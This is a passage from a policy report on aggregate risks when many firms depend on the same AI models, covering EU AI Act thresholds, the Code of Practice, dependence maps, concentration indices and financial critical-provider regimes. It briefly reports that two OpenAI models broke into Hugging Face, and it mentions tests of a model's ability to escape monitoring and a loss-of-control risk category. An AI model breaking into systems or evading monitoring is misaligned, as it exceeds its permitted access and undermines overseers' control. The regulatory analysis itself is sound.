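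Compute thresholds may also miss capable models. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26, the figure in California's law SB 53, could miss capable models if regulators relied on it alone, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended the EU's figure, 10^25, for large developers.

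The EU threshold therefore probably still covers these models, unless "considerably less" means less than a tenth. But the margin may not last. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 6 × 10^25 operations to train in 2026, an equally capable one would take 2 × 10^25 in 2027 and about 0.7 × 10^25 in 2028, which is below the threshold. Meanwhile, larger budgets would put many unremarkable models above it. The Commission could end up supervising hundreds of models while missing some that are as capable as the best of 2026.

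Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that existing rules often leave out the compute developers spend on synthetic data or on distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. EU law does better than most because Recital 111 counts compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning. With distillation, it is still hard to decide how much of the larger model's training compute to attribute to the smaller one.

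A more basic limitation of a compute threshold for aggregate risk is that it doesn't measure use. Firms that process millions of routine cases have good reason to choose a small, cheap model, so the model that the most products depend on may well fall below the 10^25 threshold. Better measures of ability would not solve this. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic wants limits on frontier development to depend on several tests, covering a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Such tests may identify dangerous models much better than compute does, but they don't measure how many people use a model.

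### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including by simulating attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers that run them against cyberattack. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. A provider that doesn't sign it has to show compliance by other means.

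Every signatory must assess four named systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers

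Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The European Commission's text suggests considering the concentration of power and risks to economic security, critical sectors, non-discrimination and democratic processes. Signatories then examine each risk's nature and sources. Possible sources include the number of business users and end-users, unreliable performance, and "colluding" or coordinating poorly with other AI systems.

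The Code may not cover most aggregate risks, because it requires a systemic risk to have three essential characteristics from the Act's definition. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant market impact, and be able to spread at scale. The Code treats a risk's growth with a model's reach as a contributing characteristic, along with speed, chain reactions and difficulty of reversal. Contributing characteristics can strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, but only if it has all three essential ones.

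Correlated failure would probably not qualify as a systemic risk, because even a simple scoring model far from the frontier can cause it, which makes the risk hard to call specific to the most capable models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. If that pattern continues, the risk grows with capability, but the Code treats such growth as only another contributing characteristic.

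Mass delegation has a better chance of being covered. Firms can hand over long and complicated work only to very capable agents, and the Code lists autonomous operation and long-term planning among its sources of risk. However, the named risk of losing control doesn't cover a hospital that has no radiologists left, because the hospital can still switch off its software, even though nobody could then read the scans. A provider could also argue that people can lose skills without using a very capable model, since the Polish endoscopists seem to have lost some of theirs after using software that only highlighted suspicious growths. The argument for including delegation is therefore strongest where only frontier models can do the work, such as running a whole department.

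Even if a provider accepted that one of these risks was systemic, it would need a way to decide how much of it is acceptable. The Code normally requires providers to do this using tiers based on a model's capabilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. For risks that don't fit this approach, a provider may use other criteria, which could in principle include a limit on how many lenders depend on one model.

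The provider sends its conclusions to the EU's AI Office in a report before it releases the model. It must update the report if something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, such as a material change in how customers use or integrate the model, which is an example the Code gives. For its most capable models, it generally has to send an updated report every six months. These updated reports could reveal growing dependence. But they would probably not cover the model update in the earlier example that introduced errors into 60,000 decisions a day, because such errors don't undermine a conclusion about pathogens or cyberattacks.

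### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

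On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on foundation models. If a dozen of these companies complained about the same model, the Office could now see the pattern. But their channel is meant for reporting breaches of the providers' duties, and a model that has become slightly worse at assessing loans would not necessarily breach any.

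In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. This serious incident showed how little the Office might learn from providers, but it is not a fair test of the Commission's new powers, which had not yet taken effect.

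Staffing may be a tighter limit than legal power. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts behind the safety chapter had supported a proposal for 100 in the AI safety unit. With 15 providers to supervise, 36 people would be more than two for each, but with 306 models, each person would have to cover eight or nine.

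### Counting a model's users

Röttger and colleagues examined how the Commission could measure reach if it decided to use it. Unlike the Code, they start from the danger that small influences on users' opinions add up when millions of people rely on the same model. Their examples include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, one that favours American customs, and one that gives misleading answers about climate change. These effects can occur even when the model is not at the frontier and the user has no bad intentions.

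Röttger and colleagues accept that risks from reach are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, since reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they think risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now", because people already use these models so widely. That seems right if it means biased answers reach millions of people. It is less certain that the answers change people's beliefs, since eight weeks of hidden persuasion had little effect on American voters.

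Under their proposal, every company that offers access to a foundation model, including cloud services that host other developers' models, would report each month how many people had sent it more than a set number of requests. The authority would add up the figures for each model. Suppose a model has 3 million users in its developer's own app and 1.2 million through a cloud company's chatbot. The developer also has 40,000 customers who connect their own software to the model, and one of these runs an app with 900,000 users. If every company reports, the total is 5.14 million. If only the developer reports, it is 3.04 million, because the cloud company's users are left out and the outside app counts as a single customer.

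Röttger and colleagues don't fix either threshold, but they suggest that companies might have to report once they have thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and that reach might count towards systemic risk once a model has millions. Nobody yet knows how users are distributed, so companies could start reporting several months before the authority sets the numbers. Surveys would be a poor substitute for these reports because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. Downloads and press coverage measure popularity rather than use.

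The method suits small influences on opinion, but it would miss much of the risk in lending or hiring because it counts only people who interact with a model directly, not those affected by automated decisions. If a model helps to reject a million loan applicants, the method does not count the applicants, though it may count the bank's staff. Röttger and colleagues justify this limit on practical grounds, since almost every internet user has some indirect contact with the major models.

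The study also excludes two subjects relevant to this report. It leaves out the effects of AI use in general, such as disruption of the labour market, because the Act regulates particular models. It also leaves out the use of a model in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance, where the damage depends more on what the model does than on how many people use it. For example, a model with 500 users could be a serious danger if they were all banks using it to manage their cash.

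### Comparison with the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 already uses reach in this way, requiring very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services. The act doesn't define systemic risk but lists four groups: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on public debate, elections and public security; and effects on health, children and gender-based violence.

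| | AI Act rules for models with systemic risk | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a company under the rules | A model with high-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission | A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Which risks count | Those specific to high-impact capabilities | Those from a service's design, operation or use |
| When the company assesses them | Before release and after material changes, under the Code | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks |
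| Outside scrutiny | External evaluators in many cases | A yearly independent audit, and data access for approved researchers |

The Digital Services Act is much better suited to small effects on many people. If a search engine slightly favoured one side of a referendum, its owner would have to consider the effect on the vote even if the software were ten years old. Researchers could also ask for data to check the owner's conclusions, but the Code doesn't provide for this in the same way.

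But this law covers only certain online services. It does not cover a company that sells a foundation model to banks or a hotel that buys pricing software, because neither is running an online platform. Its threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, would also exclude a chatbot with four million users in one small country, even though that many users were enough to change the result in the referendum example. Under the AI Act's recitals, a covered platform or search engine that builds a foundation model into its service is presumed to have met the Act's matching duties, unless significant risks appear that the older law does not cover.

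### Whether to widen the term

Some critics find the AI Act's idea of systemic risk both unclear and too narrow. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that the focus on frontier capabilities may exclude discrimination at scale and models that repeatedly invent facts, even though both can damage institutions. It argues that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better, and recommends that assessments cover collective harms and failures that arise when AI agents interact.

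The experts who led work on the safety chapter instead asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They also asked it to update the compute threshold and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, in their view, the rules would no longer cover only the most advanced models.

The experts' reading of Article 3(65) is the better one, and the staffing figures support their concern. Red-teaming and theft protection make sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but would do little about a model that leads a hundred lenders to reject the same people. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a reach criterion could burden more providers, dilute the focus on the most critical risks and strain the regulator. They also note that most of the Code's duties are general enough to cover bias as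 well as dangerous capabilities, so a provider could add bias tests to its existing reports at modest cost.

The critics are right that a narrow reading leaves out risks from wide use. The experts' position is reasonable only if another law covers those risks, and existing laws cover them only partly in lending, hiring and pricing. Legislators could reduce the conflict by defining these risks separately and attaching lighter duties to them, such as reporting user numbers and testing for bias. The developer of a widely used but less capable model would then not have to prepare for catastrophes that the model cannot cause.

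### One model at a time

As the rules stand, they cover the aggregate risks that most depend on frontier capabilities:

| Aggregate risk | Likely to be covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks that disrupt many firms at once | Yes | The Code names cyberattacks |
| Deliberate manipulation of large populations | Yes | The Code names harmful manipulation |
| An unintended political lean in a popular chatbot | Doubtful | It isn't strategic, and weaker models can have one too |
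| Errors shared by many firms | Doubtful | Modest models also produce them |
| Pricing programs that learn not to undercut each other | Doubtful | Simple trial-and-error programs did the same |
| Investors who sell together because they share a model | Doubtful | The shared model need not be advanced |
| Gradual delegation | Possibly | Some of it requires frontier agents |

Even for the risks it covers, the Code requires each provider to assess only its own models. It asks providers to consider different versions of a model "in aggregate", so a company cannot ignore an older version that many people still use. But it doesn't ask them to consider a competitor's model with the same weakness.

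Suppose two providers each supply 40 of the 100 lenders, and damage again grows with the square of the number of failures. Each provider would estimate the damage from a failure of its model at 1,600 units. If both models failed in the same month, 80 lenders would fail and the damage would be 6,400 units, twice the sum of the two estimates. Each provider could test whether its rival's model makes similar errors, but it would not know which lenders use that model or what they use it for.

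The AI Office will receive reports from both providers, so it is better placed to notice the problem. It can also ask signatories to describe how other companies have built a model into their systems. However, the Code requires this description only as far as the provider knows, and a provider that sells through vendors and cloud companies may not know which banks use its model.

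## Mapping which firms depend on which models

Banks, vendors and model developers each know their own suppliers or customers, but nobody sees the whole chain. A dependence map would combine what they know into one network of firms, products and models, with a link wherever one needs another to work. A supervisor could then trace the links from a faulty model to everyone it affects.

### What a useful map records

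A map might hold the following entry for one bank's loan-assessment tool:

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, snapshot of 3 March | Updates and retirements affect particular versions |
| Host | Cloud company X | A serving fault can affect one cloud and spare another |
| Vendors in between | Credit-tool vendor V | The bank may have no contract with the model's developer |
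| Function | Approves consumer loans up to €20,000 | Shared errors add up when firms use a model for similar decisions |
| Criticality | Serious harm after two days without it | Some outages are only a nuisance |
| Time to substitute | Six weeks with another model, or one day with staff at a third of the usual volume | Damage continues until something else takes over |

The first four entries can be looked up, but the last two take judgement. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. Whether a service is critical differs between firms and changes over time. A bank that has let its loan officers go would have to rewrite the last entry even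 if it still uses the same model.

### Models inside other products

Many firms keep a list of their suppliers, but such a list misses any model that comes inside a supplier's product. For example, *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 powered Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft built into Word. A bank that licensed Word would have listed Microsoft as the supplier and might never have thought of OpenAI.

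Suppose one bank buys access to a model from its developer, a second gets the same model inside its office software, and a third gets it inside a tool that checks customers' identities. Together, the banks' supplier lists show three suppliers, each with one customer. Someone would have to ask each supplier which model its product uses to find that all three banks depend on the same one. The Financial Stability Board calls a company hidden behind other suppliers an "nth-party" provider, since it may be the fourth or fifth in the chain.

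Sometimes there is no contract to follow. If a bank's engineers download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights) and run it on the bank's own computers, the developer may not know that the bank uses it. The developer's outages and unannounced updates don't affect the bank, but the bank still shares the model's errors with everyone else who downloaded it. Supervisors also told the Financial Stability Board that some firms report a model they bought and then modified as "third-party", while others call it "internally developed", which hides the dependence.

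### Twenty vendors and three models

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. Suppose 100 lenders buy their credit tools from 20 vendors, and each vendor serves five lenders. Twelve vendors build on model A, six on model B and two on model C. Models A and C run on one company's cloud, and model B runs on another's.

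| Layer | Shares of the lenders | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Application vendors | 20 vendors with 5% each | 500 |
| Foundation models | 60%, 30% and 10% | 4,600 |
| Clouds | 70% and 30% | 5,800 |

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Someone who looked only at the vendors would see healthy competition, even though 60 of the lenders depend on one model. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives roughly the chance that two lenders picked at random share a supplier. That chance is one in twenty for vendors and almost one in two for models.

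The index also has a direct connection to aggregate risk. Assume again that every supplier has a 1% yearly chance of failure, that suppliers fail independently, and that damage grows with the square of the number of lenders affected. For 100 lenders, this gives:

Expected damage = 0.0099 × HHI + 1

Expected damage is about 47 units a year if the failures start with the models, compared with about 6 if they start with the vendors.

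But the index leaves out most of what the map's other fields record, including criticality. If the 60 lenders on model A use it only to draft letters, while the other 40 let models B and C decide applications, then B accounts for 75% of the lending decisions, C for 25%, and A, the most popular model, for none. The index for those decisions is 6,250.

The index also doesn't measure how fast firms can switch models. In a five-day outage of model A, the 60 lenders lose a total of 300 working days if none can switch, and 60 if all can switch after a day. The index is 4,600 in both cases. If all 60 have chosen model B as their backup, B serves 90% of the lenders once they switch and the index rises to 8,200, so a map should record backups too.

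The third omission is harder to repair. The index treats different models as unrelated, but Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If the failures of any two different models have a correlation r, the damage formula needs an adjusted index:

Adjusted HHI = HHI + r × (10,000 − HHI)

With an illustrative r of 0.5, the three models score 7,300 instead of 4,600. Even 20 separate models with 5% each would score 5,250, so breaking up a concentrated market might help much less than the plain index suggests. No register can provide r, so somebody has to run the models on the same cases and compare their errors. It may be quite different for loans than for fraud.

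### Ecosystem Graphs and model family trees

Ecosystem Graphs was an early attempt to draw such a map for foundation models in general. Its creators, several of them at Stanford University, recorded datasets, models and applications, linked each to the ones it depended on, and gave each a card with details such as its licence and size. By 16 March 2023, the graph had 262 entries (64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications) from 63 organisations, joined by 356 dependencies.

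A few entries were hubs on which many others directly depended. One was The Pile, a collection of text that Meta, Microsoft, Yandex and several universities had used to train models. Another was OpenAI's ChatGPT interface, which products in a range of industries already used. A fault in either hub could pass into the many models or products built with it.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their map. They worked largely from public information and borrowed the term "dark matter" for things that must exist but that the public knows almost nothing about, such as the data behind GPT-4. The entries for GPT-4 and Claude listed no dependencies. Product dependencies were hard to find, and those of a bank's private loan tool would be harder still. Anyone could propose an entry for a maintainer to check, but the researchers also had to ask who would keep doing this work and why companies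 would help. The project proved that such a map is possible and useful, but its 70 applications were too few to show how concentrated an industry was.

Researchers can trace ancestry on a much larger scale where developers publish their models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and links fine-tuned models to the models they came from. The family trees vary widely in size and shape, and related models share more traits than unrelated ones. Jo and colleagues found clusters of models with similar errors that seemed to follow the models' origins, and researchers could use family trees to test that properly.

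Such trees are only as accurate as their labels. Model cards, the descriptions that developers post with their models, have become shorter and more often come from templates or automatic tools. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) had people check the cards, code repositories and papers. It counted a model as descended from another if its developer started with the other model's weights and then trained the model further, compressed it or merged it with other models. Copying only the architecture or code did not count. This rule leaves out distilled models, which may pick up a larger model's mistakes without inheriting its weights.

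Neither study maps dependence in the economy. A model with 500 descendants on Hugging Face may have no business users, and the models that most companies rent from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google are not on the site, so the studies could not trace them.

### What supervisors learn from surveys

Financial supervisors can simply ask firms what they use. The richest public results come from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which surveyed British financial firms in 2022 and 2024. The Financial Stability Board summarises them:

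| Finding | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses that a third party implemented | 17% | 33% |
| Top three model providers' share of all those that firms named | 18% | 44% |
| Top three cloud providers' share | – | about 75% |
| Third-party AI uses that firms rated highly material | – | 16% |
| Foundation-model uses that firms rated highly material | – | 12% |

Concentration among model providers rose quickly, but it is hard to say by how much. The 44% is a share of the names that firms gave, so a provider that runs one minor chatbot counts as much as one that screens every payment. Even if it were a true market share, the HHI could be anywhere from about 650 to about 1,900, depending on how the three providers divide it. The last two rows are more reassuring, since they suggest that losing most of the uses in place in 2024 would not have done serious damage. But those rows rest on firms'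 own judgement, and two years is a long time in AI adoption. By October 2026, nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks were using generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

Swiss supervisors found in 2024 that more than 90% of the firms using AI had chatbots from AI companies, and many small institutions relied on outside providers for all their AI. In a Japanese survey, some firms said they used open-source options to limit their reliance on particular suppliers.

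In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitored AI. It received 28 replies, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected some data on adoption, but fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. A provider can replace a model several times between annual surveys. Few authorities asked which services were critical, and there was little sign that any had studied substitutes in depth. Their surveys generally left out the AI providers.

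The board proposed indicators that would fill in much of the missing map:

- the number of financial firms that use each popular pre-trained model
- the number of critical AI services that depend on one provider, or on closely connected ones
- the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI
- the price and performance of competing services, as a rough guide to substitutes

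The first indicator comes closest to measuring shared errors, and the board lists it as a proxy for the risk that markets move together. The last is the easiest to collect because public leaderboards already compare models, but a good score is little help in estimating how long a bank would need to test and install a replacement.

### Critical providers under EU law

The EU has already built much of the machinery for a map in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers technology risks at banks, insurers and other financial firms. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the process begins. (ESMA is the EU's securities markets authority, and ICT stands for information and communication technology.) The main steps are:

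1. Each financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for ICT services.
2. The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, collect data from these registers.
3. They assess which providers are critical, considering how important a provider is to the system, whether it supports essential activities, and whether firms have alternatives.
4. They designate the critical providers and publish their names.
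5. A lead overseer can then demand information from a designated provider, investigate and inspect it, and issue recommendations.

These registers are closer to a dependence map than an ordinary supplier list is. For services that support critical or important functions, the EU's standard templates also record the main subcontractors and how easily the firm could replace the provider. The company behind a model in a vendor's loan tool could therefore appear in the register. But the templates identify companies and types of service, with no field for a model or its version. And because the registers are based on contracts, an open-weight model that a bank downloaded for free may not appear.

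Suppliers in general are worth watching. Third parties caused a third of ICT failures, according to the first annual report under DORA (reported in Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, June 2026).

The authorities designated 19 providers in November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg, along with telecoms companies, data centres and consultancies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop foundation models, but they are on the list mainly as cloud companies. The authorities have not yet designated a specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

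At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that such developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework, but there is no timetable. Until they do, overseers may monitor undesignated companies by examining how designated ones subcontract, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) suggests. For example, they could question Microsoft about a model that banks reach through its cloud, but they would have no such route to a developer that sells directly to banks.

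### The UK regime for critical third parties

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA normally recommend a supplier, and the Treasury then consults that supplier and the regulators. HM Treasury (2024) expected each case to take about six months. The Treasury can designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). It also tells the supplier which of its services are "material", and stricter rules apply to those, according to the law firm Linklaters.

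The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist model developer. The government expects the number to stay small, though the law sets no limit.

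BlackRock is a relevant addition because other financial institutions manage investments with its Aladdin platform and could end up selling at the same time. But the regime focuses on resilience, which mostly means keeping a service running or restoring it quickly. Software that runs perfectly but gives all its users the same bad advice would not obviously count as a disruption. DORA has a similar focus, so designating OpenAI or Anthropic would do more to address outages and cyberattacks than correlated errors.

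Designation doesn't take the problem off the banks' hands either. In both systems, financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers.

### Who should supply the data

A complete map would be dangerous because it would show an attacker which company to break into to disrupt the most banks. The Financial Stability Board's chair considers AI-assisted cyberattacks the most immediate concern. The map would also contain trade secrets, since model developers guard their customer lists and a trading firm may not want rivals to know which models it uses. Supervisors could keep the full map confidential and publish only summary figures, such as an HHI for each function, but outside researchers could do less with those. Harrington's test for coordinated pricing, for instance, requires data on how many competitors use a vendor's software and when they started.

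Reporting also takes time. Suppose 5,000 financial firms each have 20 AI uses to report, and each entry takes an hour. One round would take 100,000 hours, and monthly updates would take 1.2 million hours a year. Even monthly updates would miss some changes, because a vendor can switch models overnight and some products choose a model for each request. For these products, the map could record the usual share of requests that goes to each model.

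Providers' records look like a better source than an annual survey of firms. Developers bill customers by usage, so they already know who sent requests, when, and to which model version. If an update goes wrong, a developer could list the affected accounts the same day, which a survey cannot do. Only a few dozen developers and cloud companies would need to report, instead of thousands of firms.

But a developer's records cover only its direct customers. In the example with three models, the developer of model A sees 12 vendors but not the 60 lenders they serve. It also doesn't know whether a customer used the model to decide a mortgage application or to tidy up an email, or what that customer would do without the model.

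Each company should report only what it knows. The three developers would name the 20 vendors, and the vendors would name the 100 lenders, so these 23 companies, plus any cloud providers that resell access, could supply every link. The lenders would report only the uses they could not easily do without, giving the function of each, how long they could manage without it and what would replace it. Information about open-weight models would still have to come from the firms that run them. The whole map probably depends on everyone using the same names for companies and model versions.

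The main obstacle is that supervisors lack the legal power to demand this information. Most developers and vendors are outside financial supervision, and supervisors told the Financial Stability Board that this makes AI providers difficult to monitor. Under DORA, an overseer can demand information from a provider only after the authorities have designated it as critical. A narrow duty on every large model provider to report its business customers would avoid this problem. It would differ from the proposal to count a model's users for the AI Act, because use by 360 banks matters more here than use by three million people with a chatbot.

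When a model goes down, supervisors can check their map of which firms depend on it. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with trading volumes, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. The researchers could see this dependence in market data without a register of which traders used ChatGPT. If 40 lenders report trouble during an outage and a supervisor's map lists only 25 of them as users of the failed model, the supervisor can look for unrecorded dependencies among the other 15.

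## Rules aimed at total effects

Even a supervisor with a complete map would need a rule requiring someone to act on it. Environmental law and bank regulation have such rules, and their record gives some idea of what might work for AI.

### Judging a project together with others

Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations issued in 1978 also required agencies to consider a project's cumulative impact, meaning its effect added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions. Orrick's *CEQ’s Phase I NEPA Revisions* (2022) quotes the regulations' description of such effects as "individually minor but collectively significant", which would also fit the loss of Odum's marshland.

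The White House's Council on Environmental Quality removed the requirement to consider cumulative impacts from its National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) regulations in 2020. Its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022) restored the requirement. In May 2025 the Supreme Court held that agencies need not analyse upstream or downstream projects that are separate in time or space from the one under review, as Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*. The Council withdrew all its NEPA regulations that year and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. A month later the Interior Department dropped its own requirement for cumulative analysis, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

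Critics complained that nobody could say where a project's effects ended, which led to lawsuits, and that agencies afraid of losing those lawsuits wrote longer and longer reviews. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court on both the delays and the length of the reviews. NEPA also required agencies only to consider a project's effects, not to choose the less harmful option.

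EU law is stricter for protected natural sites. Under the Habitats Directive of 1992, a project needs an assessment if it is likely to affect a site significantly, alone or in combination with other plans and projects. Apart from narrow exceptions, authorities may approve the project only if they are sure it will not harm the site's integrity. In a 1999 case against Ireland about a related directive, the EU's Court of Justice objected to size thresholds that ignored combined effects, because they could let a whole class of small projects escape review.

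A protected site has a boundary and a condition that biologists can measure. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a single market, such as consumer lending in one country, where the condition to measure would be the share of applicants whom every lender rejects. But most firms start using AI without asking for a permit, so there is no obvious point at which to make the assessment, and a model update can change the effect of uses that an authority has already approved. The rule would also burden latecomers most. If an authority allowed at most 30 lenders to use the same model, the 31st would have to choose another, even though its use would be no more dangerous than the first lender's.

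### Requirements that grow with importance

Bank regulators avoid the latecomer problem by charging each large bank for its own share of the total. Under the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), 29 banks have to hold extra capital and extra debt that can absorb losses, plan for their own orderly failure, and meet stricter supervisory standards. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) sets out how the basic score works:

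Score = 10,000 × weighted average of the bank's shares of world totals

The average covers five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. A bank with an average share of 1.3% scores 130 and must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point for each further 100 points, up to 2.5%, then to 3.5% for scores above 529. JPMorgan is the only bank in the 2.5% group, and no bank is in a higher one, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

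A similar score for a foundation model could combine its share of a country's lending decisions, its share of payment screening, and the share of its users with no tested replacement. Extra capital would do little about a faulty model, so other duties, such as the notice period before the model is retired or the number of stages in a release, would have to grow with the score. The EU and UK regimes for critical providers are cruder because a supplier is either on the list or off it.

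But the bank rules are slow. BNP Paribas will have to meet a 2% buffer from 1 January 2028, based on data from 31 December 2025 (BNP Paribas, 2026). In those two years, an industry could adopt an AI model and stop using it. Banks can also make temporary adjustments at year end, when regulators take their measurements, so the Federal Reserve has proposed using annual averages for some indicators. A model developer might try something similar by selling one model under two names.

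### Remedies proposed for AI

| Remedy | Mechanism it acts on | Who bears the duty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release, with a right to stay on the old version | Updates that change many products at once | Model providers | Running two versions, and slower fixes |
| Joint failure exercises | Outages and attacks at a shared provider | An authority, with firms and providers taking part | Staff time and some disruption |
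| Tested substitutes | Outages, and loss of the ability to work without AI | Firms that use AI | A second contract and regular tests |
| Limits on concentration | Errors and outages common to one model's users | Providers, which would have to turn customers away | Some firms get a worse model |
| Randomised decisions | Rejection of the same people everywhere | Firms that make the decisions | Slightly worse selections |

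None of these would do much about shared pricing software, which New York has tackled with a ban on coordinated rent-setting.

Staged release works well against faults that show up quickly. If damage grows with the square of the number of lenders affected, an update that breaks all 100 lenders' tools does 10,000 units of damage, while one that the provider catches after the first ten does 100. Staged release works less well for bad loans, which look fine until the borrower stops paying, perhaps a year later. The provider could address this by running both versions on the same applications and having staff examine the cases where they disagree. In the earlier example of an update that raised accuracy from 90% to 92%, the versions would disagree on 80 cases in every thousand. A right to stay on the old version would help firms whose customers the update harms, but it would need an end date,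 since somebody has to pay for the old version's servers, and an exception for security fixes.

Joint exercises can find problems that no firm can find by testing alone. Suppose 60 lenders use model A, all of them name model B as their backup, and model B's provider has spare capacity for only 30. Every lender that tests the switch alone will succeed. The shortage appears only if all 60 switch on the same day, which they could rehearse on a weekend using old applications. The Bank of England already runs exercises with financial firms for sector-wide disruption and could add this scenario.

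Even without a rule, firms have good reason to keep a substitute, because they lose business in an outage. The case for requiring one is that an outage also harms others, such as companies waiting for a payment that a bank can no longer screen. A substitute that makes the same mistakes as the original still helps in an outage, but it doesn't reduce correlated errors.

### Lotteries for borderline applicants

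Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that firms should leave some decisions to chance. They start from the philosopher John Broome's view that if two patients need one kidney and one has a marginally stronger claim, it is unfair to give the other no chance. Broome recommends a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims. Because a patient with a 1% chance of survival could then beat one with a 99% chance, Jain and colleagues also propose a partial lottery, which randomizes only the less clear cases.

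Suppose an employer can interview 24 of 96 applicants. It invites the top 12 and draws the other 12 by lottery from the next 24, with better odds for those ranked higher. In simulations with 1,000 people, this kind of lottery lowered the expected value of the selections by about 2%. With more than two employers, it cut the share of people whom every employer rejected by over 20%.

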